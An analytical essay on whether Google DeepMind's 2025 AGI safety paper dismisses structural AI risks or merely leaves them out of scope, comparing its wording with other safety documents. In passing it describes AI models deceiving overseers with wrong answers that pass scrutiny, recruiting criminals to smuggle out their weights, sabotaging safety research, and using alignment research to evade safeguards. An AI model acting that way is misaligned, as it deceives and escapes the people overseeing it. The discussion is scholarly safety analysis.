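# Out of scope or dismissed? How AI developers exclude structural risk from their safety work

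## What are structural risks, and what did Google DeepMind's 2025 paper set out to cover?

Structural risks from artificial intelligence are harms that come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and that changing one person or system would not have prevented. In April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The paper names four areas of risk, including structural risks. It proposes technical measures against two of the others, misuse and misalignment, but puts structural risks outside its scope and discusses them in about one of its 108 pages. The exclusion may reflect only the limits of a single paper, or it may reflect a view that technical safety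 work need not address structural risks.

### Where the term comes from

The term "structural risk" comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay for the policy site Lawfare. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Analysts at the time mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm, such as by faking a voice for a phishing call. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the division useful but argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. As a result, they argued, remedies also concentrate on that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on plainly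 dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits.

Their example was the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and this helped to spread a war that many states entered for defensive reasons. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but their argument requires only that a technology can do great damage while working properly in the hands of people who mean no harm.

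The term "structural" comes from social science, where "structure" means the environment and incentives that people act within and "agency" means what they choose to do there. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the two by asking what would have to change to reduce the risk. People concerned with misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, while people concerned with accidents want a more careful or competent engineer. Both groups assume that one agent could have substantially reduced the chance of harm by behaving differently. People who take a structural perspective assume that, in many situations, the level of risk would stay about the same after any such change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

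They argue that influence runs in both directions. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, for example by making a nuclear state less sure of its defences. The situation can also change the AI, as it did before an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

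The Uber case is an awkward example if structural risk is a third kind of risk beside accidents and misuse. An engineer could presumably have prevented the death by leaving the brake on, so it was an accident by the test of whether one agent could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The pressure behind it was structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly wrote of a structural *perspective*, which can show something about any harm, including harms that at first look like plain accidents or misuse.

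Others soon used the term for a class of harms. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, limited accidents to technical failures and misuse to direct misapplication. They used "structural risks" for the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions, such as joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions. They also considered work on these risks part of a responsible developer's job.

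Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, illustrated this class of risk with an invented case from farming. An AI platform forecasts that maize yields will drop by 20 per cent within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Although the forecast is sound, it could send prices up sharply, lead growers to hoard and leave poor people in other countries without food. A regulator would find no culprit or bug. Even so, they suggested that the platform's operator choose carefully who receives the forecast and on what conditions, and work with the bodies that monitor food prices.

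Dafoe is also one of the 2025 paper's thirty authors, and its section on structural risks cites the 2019 essay. The group therefore knew the argument first-hand when it set the paper's scope. His authorship is much weaker evidence of who chose that scope, or why.

### What the 2025 paper covers

Shah and colleagues cover only *severe harm*, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". For most risks, they favour releasing a technology in stages, watching for trouble and tightening the safeguards where it appears. This approach fails when the first incident would already be a disaster. They cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation beforehand.

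Google DeepMind's 2025 paper gives no exact threshold for severity. A self-driving car crash falls below it, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes, and the permanent destruction of humanity falls above it. For harms between these two, the paper leaves the judgement to society and says it is not Google DeepMind's to make.

The plan has other limits. It concerns AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build by 2030. They leave the novel dangers of superintelligence, which would be far more capable, to later research. They also concentrate on technical measures. They propose to counter misuse by testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, restricting who can access them and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that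 make up the model) from theft. They propose to counter misalignment with better supervision during training, with monitoring and restricted access as a second defence in case the training fails.

Shah and colleagues group AI risks that call for similar remedies, rather than sorting them by type of disaster, such as cyberattacks, engineered pandemics or loss of human control. The remedy depends first on who, if anyone, intends the harm. For example, a hostile user and a hostile AI system require different defences even when both target the same power station.

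| Area | Who intends the harm | Example from Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent | An AI system gives answers that survive human scrutiny, though it knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | Nobody | An AI agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut |
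| Structural risks | Nobody | AI systems take on more and more political and economic responsibilities, and people gradually lose control |

This grouping splits up some familiar dangers. The first International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, had distinguished several ways for people to lose control of AI, which Shah and colleagues place in different areas. They class loss of control as misuse if somebody causes it deliberately, misalignment if an AI system takes control against its developer's wishes, and structural risk if control slips away passively, through what other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

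"Knowingly" has a very wide meaning here. An AI system "knows" whatever is present in the model or its training process, including things it could never put into words. Shah and colleagues therefore count a lending system that marks down applicants from minority groups as misaligned, since the bias is in the model, where a developer could in principle find it. Many people would call that a structural injustice. A system that jokes about death with a user, having no information that the user is at a funeral, has instead made a mistake, because the reason for the harm lay outside the model. So the plan covers some social harms, provided their source can be located inside a single system.

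Shah and colleagues warn that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights, for example, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Samuel Albanie, a co-author, gave the same warning in Filan's (2025) podcast episode about the paper, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, and said the areas are mainly useful for organising the remedies. In the company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call mistakes "accidents", the word used in the older two-way division.

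### Two definitions of structural risk

Intent separates misuse and misalignment from mistakes and structural risks, but it doesn't separate mistakes from structural risks, since nobody intends either. Shah and colleagues define structural risk twice, and the definitions differ on this point.

The first definition is in the extended abstract, the long summary at the front of the paper. It describes structural risks as harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Alignment and safety controls, which a developer controls, are additions to the 2019 question. An overview diagram gives a looser version, in which "no single agent is at fault". Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, had earlier written in a comment on *Why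 I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a structural problem was one where no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The two versions can give different answers, however. If every company in a race cuts corners on safety, each of them may be to blame although none could have stopped the race alone.

The second definition opens the paper's Section 4.4, on structural risks. It requires that no human or AI intends the harm, and that the cause extends over a long enough period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. The first condition rules out misuse and misalignment. The second rules out mistakes, which Shah and colleagues restrict to sequences of outputs short enough that society around the system stays roughly constant while the system produces them. This definition does not mention what a single change could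 have prevented.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give an example from nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. If AI became so good at collecting and processing data that a rival could track missiles and submarines that used to be safe, a state that feared losing its weapons in a crisis would have a reason to fire first, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The fighting need not involve any AI.

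By the first definition this is a structural risk, because another leader in the same position would feel the same pressure and no AI system has a fault to correct. A leader who holds fire does prevent that particular war, but the 2019 essay implies that the question concerns the level of risk and not a single launch. By the second definition the case is doubtful, because somebody orders the strike and intends the damage, and a crisis may last only days. It fits if one traces the cause back to the slow spread of tracking technology, which took years and which nobody meant as a step towards war. But then the classification depends on how far back one traces the causes, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had objected to looking only a short way back.

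If that argument fails, the case fits none of the four areas. No user has told an AI system to do harm, and no AI system has defied its developer or made a mistake. Shah and colleagues allow for such gaps by saying that the areas are not exhaustive. Still, the first definition is better for asking what a developer could do about a structural risk, because it identifies the things a developer can change and makes a checkable claim about them.

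### The paper's own examples

Shah and colleagues end Section 4.4 with problems that other writers have raised, sorted by scale. At the individual level, AI entertainment and AI companions may draw people away from more genuine pursuits and relationships. People may lose their sense of achievement as AI systems do more of their work. And if most information comes from AI, they may no longer know what to trust.

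The paper's first societal example is gradual loss of control. It also lists misinformation and growing inequality, which make a democracy harder to run, and surveillance that could keep a dictatorship in place indefinitely. A society might also freeze its values without noticing if everyone turned to the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. The paper also includes the possibility that AI systems are conscious, which would raise the question of how people ought to treat them. Its only global example is a shift in the balance between attack and defence, for instance because AI makes it easier to attack and deny responsibility. A footnote adds most of the harms that could follow from failing to align many AI systems with many people at once.

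The list is looser than either definition. Neglecting friends for an AI companion fits the first definition poorly, because the person could stop or the company could redesign the companion. Dictatorship fits the second poorly, because the dictator intends it. Whether AI systems are conscious is a question about what they are at least as much as about how people interact with them. The list seems to be a collection of worries that don't fit the other three areas, and the definitions seem to be an attempt to say afterwards what those worries have in common.

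Even the list of structural risks is a little unsettled. In the interview with Filan, Albanie gave AI suffering as an example of a risk entirely outside the paper's scope, but Section 4.4 includes the closely related question of consciousness among the structural risks. Albanie also described a case missing from the list, in which harm builds up bit by bit across many actors and perhaps across several developers' systems, and said that the approach does not explicitly handle it.

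Shah and colleagues add that these examples may or may not amount to severe harm. For some of them, the doubt is reasonable. A weaker sense of achievement at work is a loss, but nobody would plan for it as they would for a pandemic. A permanent loss of human control over politics and the economy, however, would surely pass any threshold that society might set. The paper's measure of severity still fits this example badly, because it uses the word "incident", which suggests an event with a date, and a loss of control that takes decades has no such date.

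## What is the difference between leaving a risk out of scope and dismissing it?

Writers can leave a risk out of a document because of the document's purpose or because of what they believe about the risk. On the scope-limitation reading of the 2025 paper, structural risks matter and may be open to technical work, but Google DeepMind's researchers chose not to cover them there. Readers can check whether the paper includes a plan against structural risks without knowing what those risks are like. On the dismissal reading, structural risks are not technical problems, meaning that no developer could reduce them by changing a model, its training, its testing or the safeguards around its use, so no technical safety programme needs to cover them. Whether that is true depends on the nature of structural risks, not on what Google DeepMind published.

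Dismissing a risk means making a claim about it, while leaving it out of scope does not. If a textbook on heart disease has no chapter on cancer, readers don't infer that its author thinks cancer is untreatable. A heart specialist who did believe that medicine could do nothing about cancer would be wrong. The missing chapter alone doesn't show whether the author holds that belief.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) limits its scope without dismissing what it leaves out. It lists research topics that came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The list is limited to technical research and excludes research on policy, but the paper does not suggest that policy research is less useful or less urgent, and it describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. Because it excludes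 only a type of work, it can still list technical research on measuring how AI affects jobs and the spread of misinformation, on monitoring many AI systems at once, and on helping economic and security institutions adapt. Shah and colleagues instead exclude a type of harm, which also rules out technical research on that harm.

Leaving a risk out of scope can have consequences if enough researchers do it, even when none of them means to dismiss the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that how researchers define their field affects what they read, whom they work with, which projects get priority and which experts politicians listen to. They object to two common definitions of AI safety. One restricts the field to catastrophes from future systems, and the other makes it a branch of safety engineering, which excludes work such as proposals to license the training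 of very large models. They would define AI safety to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

Shah and colleagues draw both boundaries, covering only severe harm and concentrating on technical measures. But they are describing one company's plan, which needs limits that a whole field may not. The objection applies to them only if readers, or the company itself, treat the plan as a list of everything that safety work should include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a useful distinction between the concept people believe they are applying and the concept that actually guides what they do. A developer could sincerely describe an exclusion as a matter of scope and still run its safety work as though nobody needed to address the excluded risk.

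### The positions in between

Dismissal is the strongest of at least six positions a writer might hold when leaving out a risk. A writer can hold any one of them without the others.

- Not in this paper. The document does not cover the risk, and nothing follows about the risk itself.
- Not yet. Work on the risk would be premature, because nobody knows enough about the danger to design a remedy. A writer can think this about a risk that is both technical and potentially catastrophic.
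- Not severe enough. The harm is real but falls below the level that concerns the document. A developer might treat self-driving car crashes as an urgent engineering problem and still leave them out of a plan for disasters.
- Not for a developer to solve. Somebody else has the power, or the right, to deal with the risk.
- Not solvable by technical means alone. Engineering would help, but only together with laws, norms or institutions.
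- Not a technical problem at all. No change that a developer could make to its systems would reduce the risk.

A developer may leave a problem to somebody else because it lacks the power to solve it or because it lacks the right to. Shah and colleagues give an example of the first when they discuss races between companies. If one developer presses ahead with no regard for safety, restraint by the others may achieve very little. As an example of the second, a company might be able to reduce political conflict by training its assistant to nudge every user towards moderate opinions, but many people would think it had no right to do so.

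The last two positions are easy to confuse, and the confusion is older than AI safety. Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) described "no technical solution problems". He took the idea from Wiesner and York, who had concluded that the nuclear arms race left both sides with more military power and less security, and that science could not get them out of it. His simplest example was noughts and crosses, where nobody can beat an opponent who understands it without abandoning the game, for example by cheating. His main example was population growth. Whatever one makes of his argument about it, he thought the problem so serious that people should stop waiting for better strains of wheat to solve it. He plainly did not think a problem unimportant because it had no technical solution.

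Hardin's phrase "no technical solution" also means less than it seems to. He defines a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in human values. Techniques may therefore still reduce a problem that has no technical solution. In his own example, pollution, each factory owner finds it cheaper to dump waste than to clean it, so Hardin recommended laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat the waste first. Pollution has no technical solution by his definition, yet without treatment technology such a law could only shut the factory.

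The lack of a purely technical solution is a poor reason for leaving a risk out of technical work, because too many risks lack one, including misuse. Shah and colleagues point out that if one developer adds safeguards and its rivals do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system, yet they give misuse a long chapter. Showing that a risk is not a technical problem at all would justify leaving it out, but this is much harder, because a single technical measure that reduced the risk would refute the claim. Structural risks are a broad class, so somebody would have to make the case for each risk separately.

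### Four questions to ask of an exclusion

The wording of an exclusion usually gives some sign of whether its writers are dismissing the risk or only leaving it out of scope. It helps to check whether they say the risk matters, whether their reason for excluding it concerns the document or the risk itself, whether they leave room for later technical work, and whether they say who should act.

Saying that a risk matters is easy, so it is weak evidence of concern, though it does rule out the reading that the writers think the risk trivial. Their reason for excluding the risk is more informative. It may be about the document, such as "this paper describes one company's plan", or about the risk itself, such as "nothing a developer does would help". Some reasons fall between these, such as "nobody knows enough yet", which is about the state of knowledge and may change.

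Developers who leave room for later technical work on a risk are postponing it rather than dismissing it. If they say what evidence would change their minds, others can hold them to it. Developers hand a risk to someone else only if they name who should act; otherwise they have dropped it. A company that says governments must deal with a problem has at least made a claim that governments can dispute.

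These questions apply only to what a company publishes, so they cannot reveal its motives. A company that wanted to avoid a subject permanently could publish a well-worded scope limitation every year.

### The 2025 paper's other exclusions

Shah and colleagues leave out several things, including structural risks. The other exclusions show how they write when they leave something out for an ordinary reason.

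| Left out | Does it matter? | Reason | Later technical work | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that are not severe | Yes, "also important" | They suit a different strategy | Yes, as problems appear in use | Those who release the technology, by implication |
| Mistakes | Yes, where the stakes are extreme | Severe harm is less likely | Yes, with four measures listed | Developers and users of AI, by implication |
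| Goal drift | Yes, if AI learns much better while running | Current systems seem too weak | Yes, with a capability to watch | Future researchers |
| New risks from superintelligence | Yes | Nobody knows what it could do | Yes | Future researchers, with help from AI |
| Governance | "equally if not more important" | The paper covers one company's approach | Does not apply | All leading developers and wider society |

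Mistakes are the clearest case of a risk left out of scope for a reason about the risk itself, but not dismissed. Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. Any defences built against deliberate attack should also stop accidents. They then list four ways that engineering can reduce the remaining risk. Developers can make AI systems more capable, keep them out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous, have a separate system check their actions, and release them in stages. A separate checking system, for example, helped to keep a data centre within safe limits while an AI system controlled its cooling.

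Shah and colleagues' estimate that severe mistakes are unlikely is open to question. They name two settings where a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm. One is scientific research in which an AI system develops a harmful technology without realising it. The other is military use, where competition might lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the danger. One of their remedies is to keep AI out of such settings, and they cite an affirmation by the leaders of the United States and China that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But competition makes such a restriction hard to keep, so their estimate depends in part on how well states manage a structural pressure that the paper leaves out.

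Shah and colleagues postponed the risk of goal drift rather than dismissing it. An AI system that learned a great deal while running might revise its understanding of the world so much that its goals changed too, and its safety training might no longer hold. They thought this was unlikely to happen soon because systems at the time seemed far too weak at learning while running, an earlier forecast had AI lagging behind people at this skill for a long time, and the design that makes models quick to train also limits long chains of reasoning. They also pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Because they named the capability to watch, we can check whether their reasons still hold. Leading AI models now score very highly on the first version of those puzzles. This doesn't show that a model can overturn its own picture of the world, and the other arguments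 may still hold. But one reason for waiting no longer applies, so the question is worth looking at again.

Shah and colleagues defend waiting to address risks that now seem remote. They argue that AI capabilities seldom jump when computing power and research effort grow steadily, so such risks should become visible before they arrive, and that early remedies are likely to be wrong. The argument depends on safety research speeding up along with the rest of AI research. For superintelligence, they expect AI systems to do much of the safety research, with each generation helping to align the next. They note that this works only if the earlier generation is aligned, since a system that is merely contained might sabotage research that people could not easily check.

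Shah and colleagues' exclusion of governance comes closest to the exclusion in the Singapore document. They call their technical plan only half of the picture and say that every leading developer would have to adopt the necessary safeguards. They put issues that need wider social engagement out of scope because they are describing Google DeepMind's approach, and they acknowledge that this limits the document. The same four questions give a more mixed result for structural risks.

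### An exclusion that goes further

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to dismissal. The February preprint catalogues risks from AI in Indian public digital services, beginning with education and lending. Its name stands for "AI Safety, Trust, & Risk Assessment" and has no connection with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Most of the team works at Ashoka University in India, with one member from the EkStep Foundation, which funded the work, and one from DoNew.

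The catalogue includes only AI safety risks, meaning risks that a new version of the AI system could conceivably mitigate. A lending model that penalises lower-caste applicants qualifies, because developers could train it on better data. So does a tool that lets users make malicious deepfakes, because developers could add safeguards. An autonomous weapon that kills the people its operators meant to kill does not qualify, because it is working as designed.

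The preprint puts broader social risks, such as loss of mental skills, disruption of the labour market and digital addiction, in a separate group. It describes them as ill-defined and says they "cannot be solved through technical iteration alone". It also counts them among "the most existential threats posed by AI", so it does not treat them as minor. It sets them apart because of the nature of the risks, not because of its own length or purpose. It says that such risks often need changes in governance and regulation, but not who should make those changes.

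Aggarwal and colleagues' reason for excluding these risks is also inconsistent with their own test. They ask whether a new version could *mitigate* a risk, but exclude these risks because new versions alone could not *solve* them. A better system could reduce many risks without eliminating them. Digital addiction is an obvious example. Their catalogue includes educational apps that keep pupils hooked with casino-style prizes, which a developer could remove in the next update. It also includes lawyers who lose skills by relying on chatbots, unemployment in routine IT jobs, and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, all of which closely resemble risks that the preprint excludes.

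Near the end, they give a different reason for leaving out some of the same risks. They say that economy-wide job losses and long-term decline in human thinking remain speculative in India's present use of AI, and that such possibilities "merit serious inquiry". Better evidence from Indian workplaces and schools could overturn this reason. It would not answer the earlier objection that technical work alone cannot solve these problems, because that would remain true however many jobs disappeared.

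## Which reading does the paper's wording support?

The wording mostly supports the scope-limitation reading. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper, but they call them serious and write twice that technical work will help with them. They could not consistently write that if they thought engineering was useless against these risks. Their reasons for the exclusion are harder to classify, because most concern the risks themselves and would apply just as well to a longer paper or another company's plan.

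### The exclusion, passage by passage

Shah and colleagues say five times, in slightly different words, that they exclude structural risks. A sixth passage, on governance, is about some of the same issues but doesn't mention structural risks.

| Passage | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extended abstract, "Risk areas" | "out of scope of this paper" | The category is much bigger, and each risk often needs its own approach. The risks are also much harder for a developer to address, as they often need new norms or institutions |
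| Extended abstract, "Limitations" | "we do not address structural risks" | They need bespoke approaches |
| Introduction, on governance | "out of scope" (governance issues only) | The paper is about Google DeepMind's approach |
| Section 2.1, on gradual disempowerment | "out of scope for this paper" | It will need a bespoke approach |
| Section 4.4, second paragraph | "out of the scope of this report" | The problems are complex, what counts as a solution may be a political question, and a single technical solution for all or most of them is unlikely |
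| Section 4.4, last sentence | "out-of-scope of this report" | None |

Shah and colleagues give their fullest statement in the extended abstract, where they write that structural risks "often" need their own approach and "often" need new norms or institutions. Under "Limitations", a few pages later, they drop "often" and write that structural risks "require bespoke approaches". Readers who check the limitations to see what the plan leaves out will find only this blunter sentence. It is probably a shortened version of the earlier statement, since Shah and colleagues add nothing in between that would justify the change.

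Section 2.1 discusses only one structural risk, gradual disempowerment. Shah and colleagues write that they "expect" it to need a bespoke approach, which is a prediction about remedies. The exclusion also fits badly with a rule they set out just before it, that for any given risk developers can either propose research and safeguards now or wait for more evidence about the AI capabilities behind the risk. Shah and colleagues propose no research on gradual disempowerment, and they don't say they are waiting to see what AI systems can do.

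Shah and colleagues never give slowness as a reason for leaving structural risks out, though they could have. Section 4.4 defines structural risks partly by their slowness, and a slow danger can more safely wait for evidence. But the argument would be awkward for them, because they think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development and leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to new problems.

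Shah and colleagues treat governance and structural risks separately. Under "Limitations", after discussing governance, they write that "in addition" they do not address structural risks. So neither their praise of governance nor the scope limitation they give for it, that the paper describes one company's approach, extends to structural risks. The governance passage in the introduction is easy to misread as covering structural risks too, because its example, a race between developers, is a structural risk by the definition in the extended abstract.

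Shah and colleagues don't return to structural risks in the conclusion or in Section 6.9, which lists research areas that their plan leaves out. They exclude areas such as agent foundations (theoretical work on what agents are and how they reason) and the science of deep learning because these typically aren't mature enough to be sure of helping soon. They add that they "would be keen to incorporate them into our approach given sufficient evidence", but they make no such offer for structural risks.

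The company's announcement omits the exclusion. Dragan and colleagues call the approach "systematic and comprehensive" and write that it explores all four areas of risk, "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment". Someone who read only the announcement would expect a less detailed plan for structural risks, but the paper has none. The announcement also blurs the areas themselves, since its section on misuse defines misuse as deliberate but includes the risk that AI could sway public beliefs with "unintended societal consequences". Announcements simplify, so this is weak evidence of what the company thinks about structural risks, but four of the paper's authors, Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan, Shane Legg and Four Flynn, put their names to this one.

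### The reasons

Shah and colleagues' argument that structural risks are a large and varied category depends partly on how they organized the paper. They group risks by remedy, but by their own account structural risks often don't share one, so this method gives them no common plan. That is a fair reason not to cover every structural risk in one paper, but it doesn't justify leaving them all out, because they could have picked one or two. For a single risk such as gradual disempowerment, the size of the category is irrelevant, and "bespoke" can only mean that the paper's strategies for misuse and misalignment wouldn't be enough.

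Shah and colleagues' claim that structural risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address" is about power, since companies can retrain a model but can't pass a law or create an international body. "Much harder" still allows that a developer could do something. Shah and colleagues also keep misuse in their plan, although they describe it in much the same way. They write that AI could disrupt the institutions that now stop most people from causing disasters on purpose, such as police forces, laws and social norms. They expect that society will need time to build "proliferation controls, norms, guardrails, legal regime, incentives and monitoring". Political institutions may also have to adapt to AI that makes persuasion cheaper or more effective.

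So a need for new norms and institutions can't be enough to put a risk out of scope. That should depend on how much a developer can achieve before they exist. Shah and colleagues answer this question in detail for misuse, but they don't try to answer it for even one example of a structural risk.

Shah and colleagues' point about political discussion concerns who has the right to decide. They write that "what should count as a solution" may need a debate among many parties. Everyone agrees that a power cut is a failure, so an engineer can test whether a fix works. But people disagree about how much inequality a society should accept, or whether an AI companion is a bad substitute for a friend or better than having no friend. Until they settle such questions, a developer has no agreed measure of success, and a company that chose one alone would be making a political choice for everyone else.

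This is probably the best reason, but it covers only the contested cases. Shah and colleagues also leave it to society to decide which harms are severe, but they go ahead with their plan because some cases are clear. Some structural risks are also clear. Most people would agree without debate that humanity should not permanently lose control of its own affairs, even if they disagreed about how to prevent it.

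### "A single technical solution"

In the sentence in Section 4.4 that comes closest to dismissal, Shah and colleagues call it unlikely that there will be "a single technical solution for all or most" structural risks. This does not rule out technical solutions to particular structural risks, though a quick reader could take it that way.

No single vaccine prevents all or most infectious diseases, yet doctors can vaccinate against many of them. Similarly, the sentence would still be true if every structural risk on the list had its own technical solution, or if one technique solved a third of them. The word "unlikely" also leaves open the possibility that someone will find a general solution.

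Shah and colleagues doubt that any single solution would work for most structural risks. Someone who dismisses these risks as non-technical makes the stronger claim that no technical measure would help with any of them, which doesn't follow from that doubt. The sentence also concerns only solutions, not measures that would merely reduce a risk.

The sentence would be equally true of misuse. Shah and colleagues keep misuse in their plan and use several defences against it, which they call "defense in depth", because they don't expect any single defence to be enough.

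The wording suggests that they didn't believe the stronger claim, that no structural risk has a technical solution, or at least weren't ready to defend it. The sentence doesn't rule out that they believed it and chose milder words. But in a paper about technical safety, the stronger claim would have been a much better reason for the exclusion, and they could have made it in one short sentence. Whatever they believed, the sentence is a weak argument for the exclusion, because it explains why the paper has no general remedy for structural risks but not why it has no particular ones.

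### What technical work can contribute

Immediately after excluding structural risks in the extended abstract, Shah and colleagues try to keep readers from taking the exclusion as a dismissal. "This is not to say that nothing is done for structural risks", they write, because much of the paper's technical work "will also be relevant" to them. For example, they say, techniques for aligning models to "arbitrary training targets" would let governments "regulate models to fuzzy specifications".

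In alignment training, developers choose a target, a description or signal of the behaviour they want, and train the model to meet it. If the techniques work for any target, the target doesn't have to come from the developer. Suppose a government wanted AI companions not to exploit lonely people. Nobody could write that as an exact rule, such as a list of forbidden sentences, but a model that could learn a loosely worded standard, roughly as a new employee does, could still follow it. The government could then regulate how the companion behaves. Otherwise, it might have to choose between banning the product and leaving it alone.

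On this account, a change in training would help to reduce a structural risk, so the risk is at least partly a technical problem. That contradicts the strict form of dismissal. In the example, however, the developer supplies only the means, and a regulator has to decide what to ask for. If no regulator asks, or a dictatorship does, the technique may not reduce the risk at all. Section 4.4 makes a more modest claim, that better alignment techniques "will at least improve our ability to implement solutions", which still leaves somebody else to find those solutions.

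Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues describe technical work on some of the problems they list as structural, without calling it work on structural risk. In a section on the benefits of AGI, they discuss Concordia, a tool that lets researchers fill a simulated world with AI agents and watch how they interact. They suggest using it to study whether policies work and to study the spread of misinformation, which is on their list of structural risks.

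Shah and colleagues' plan against misuse includes "societal readiness", which means using AI to strengthen society's defences, such as by quickly patching security flaws in critical infrastructure. In his interview with Filan, co-author Samuel Albanie described this as contributing AI's own skills to "the hardening of many bits of societal infrastructure". A shift in the balance between attack and defence is also on the list of structural risks, and patching pushes that balance back towards the defender. The paper therefore includes at least one technical measure against structural risks, even though it puts them out of scope. This isn't a contradiction, because Shah and colleagues had warned that their risk areas overlap.

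A footnote supports the same reading. In it, Shah and colleagues class most failures to align many AI systems with many people as structural risks, while acknowledging that other researchers have treated such failures as part of alignment. The failures count as structural because of where the paper sets the boundary between the two categories.

The phrase "out of scope" is neutral on its own, since Shah and colleagues also use it for mistakes, which they clearly think engineering can address.

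### Signs of dismissal

Some of the wording does lean towards dismissal. Just before listing examples of structural risks, Shah and colleagues remark in brackets that these "may or may not count as severe harm". The paper covers only severe harm, so they could easily have justified the exclusion by concluding that structural risks weren't severe. They give almost exactly that reason for mistakes, but not for structural risks. The bracketed remark comes after they have given their reasons, and their introduction describes Section 4, which covers all four areas, as identifying "several types of severe risks".

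The remark is probably a hedge, in keeping with their view that society should decide what is severe. But they estimate how likely mistakes are to cause severe harm without doing the same for structural risks, so a reader can't tell whether they judged structural risks less pressing or never made that judgement.

The promise of "future work" is also vague. In the last sentence of Section 4.4, Shah and colleagues leave "the development of approaches to tackle them" to the future, without saying who would develop the approaches or whether they would be technical. Academic papers use the phrase so often that it is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with goal drift is more telling, because they name a capability to watch for goal drift, but for structural risks they name neither a sign to watch for nor a person or body to do the watching.

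The lack of a date matters less. Shah and colleagues set no date for work on goal drift or superintelligence either, and Rohin Shah, the first author, distrusts promises about future work in general. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that two or three years earlier, people in the field liked the idea of adding alignment research to AI models' training data, so that the models would be better at helping with it. Opinion has since moved towards filtering it out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to add the data would now be bound to a bad idea. He also described Google as "very paranoid about commitments". Shah and colleagues would therefore be very unlikely to promise work on structural risks by a certain year, whatever they thought of those risks. But they could have said what evidence would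 make them reconsider the question, as they did for goal drift, without committing to a method.

The text therefore rules out the strict form of dismissal. It leaves open two milder positions: that technical work helps only alongside laws and institutions, and that somebody other than the developer has to take the lead. Shah and colleagues seem to hold both. Both positions go beyond describing what the paper covers, which is why the exclusion can look like a scope limitation in one sentence and a dismissal in the next. Shah and colleagues could have chosen their subject without giving a reason, but since they gave reasons about the risks, it is fair to ask whether those reasons are true.

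### What the authors have said about it

Two of the authors have made public remarks that bear on the exclusion, though neither explains it directly. In Filan's interview, recorded just after the paper came out, Albanie described the paper as a research agenda for "some of the severe risks" from AGI. He and Filan never discussed structural risks by name, but they did discuss a related problem, in which one AI system asks another for information that would help it do harm. Filan suggested that working out which information would be dangerous to hand over was close to a technical question. Albanie replied that it was "deferred and left out of scope for this technical document", that people were thinking about it a lot, and that he expected significantly more work on it.

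So Albanie, at least, could call a problem out of scope without implying that it wasn't technical. His answer is limited evidence about Section 4.4, because he agreed with Filan that he had worked mostly on the paper's assumptions about how AGI will develop, and that part contains none of the exclusion passages. He also said he had been thinking about tools to help people who allocate resources make better decisions if AI progress becomes very fast. That is technical work in support of institutions, although he didn't present it as a response to structural risks.

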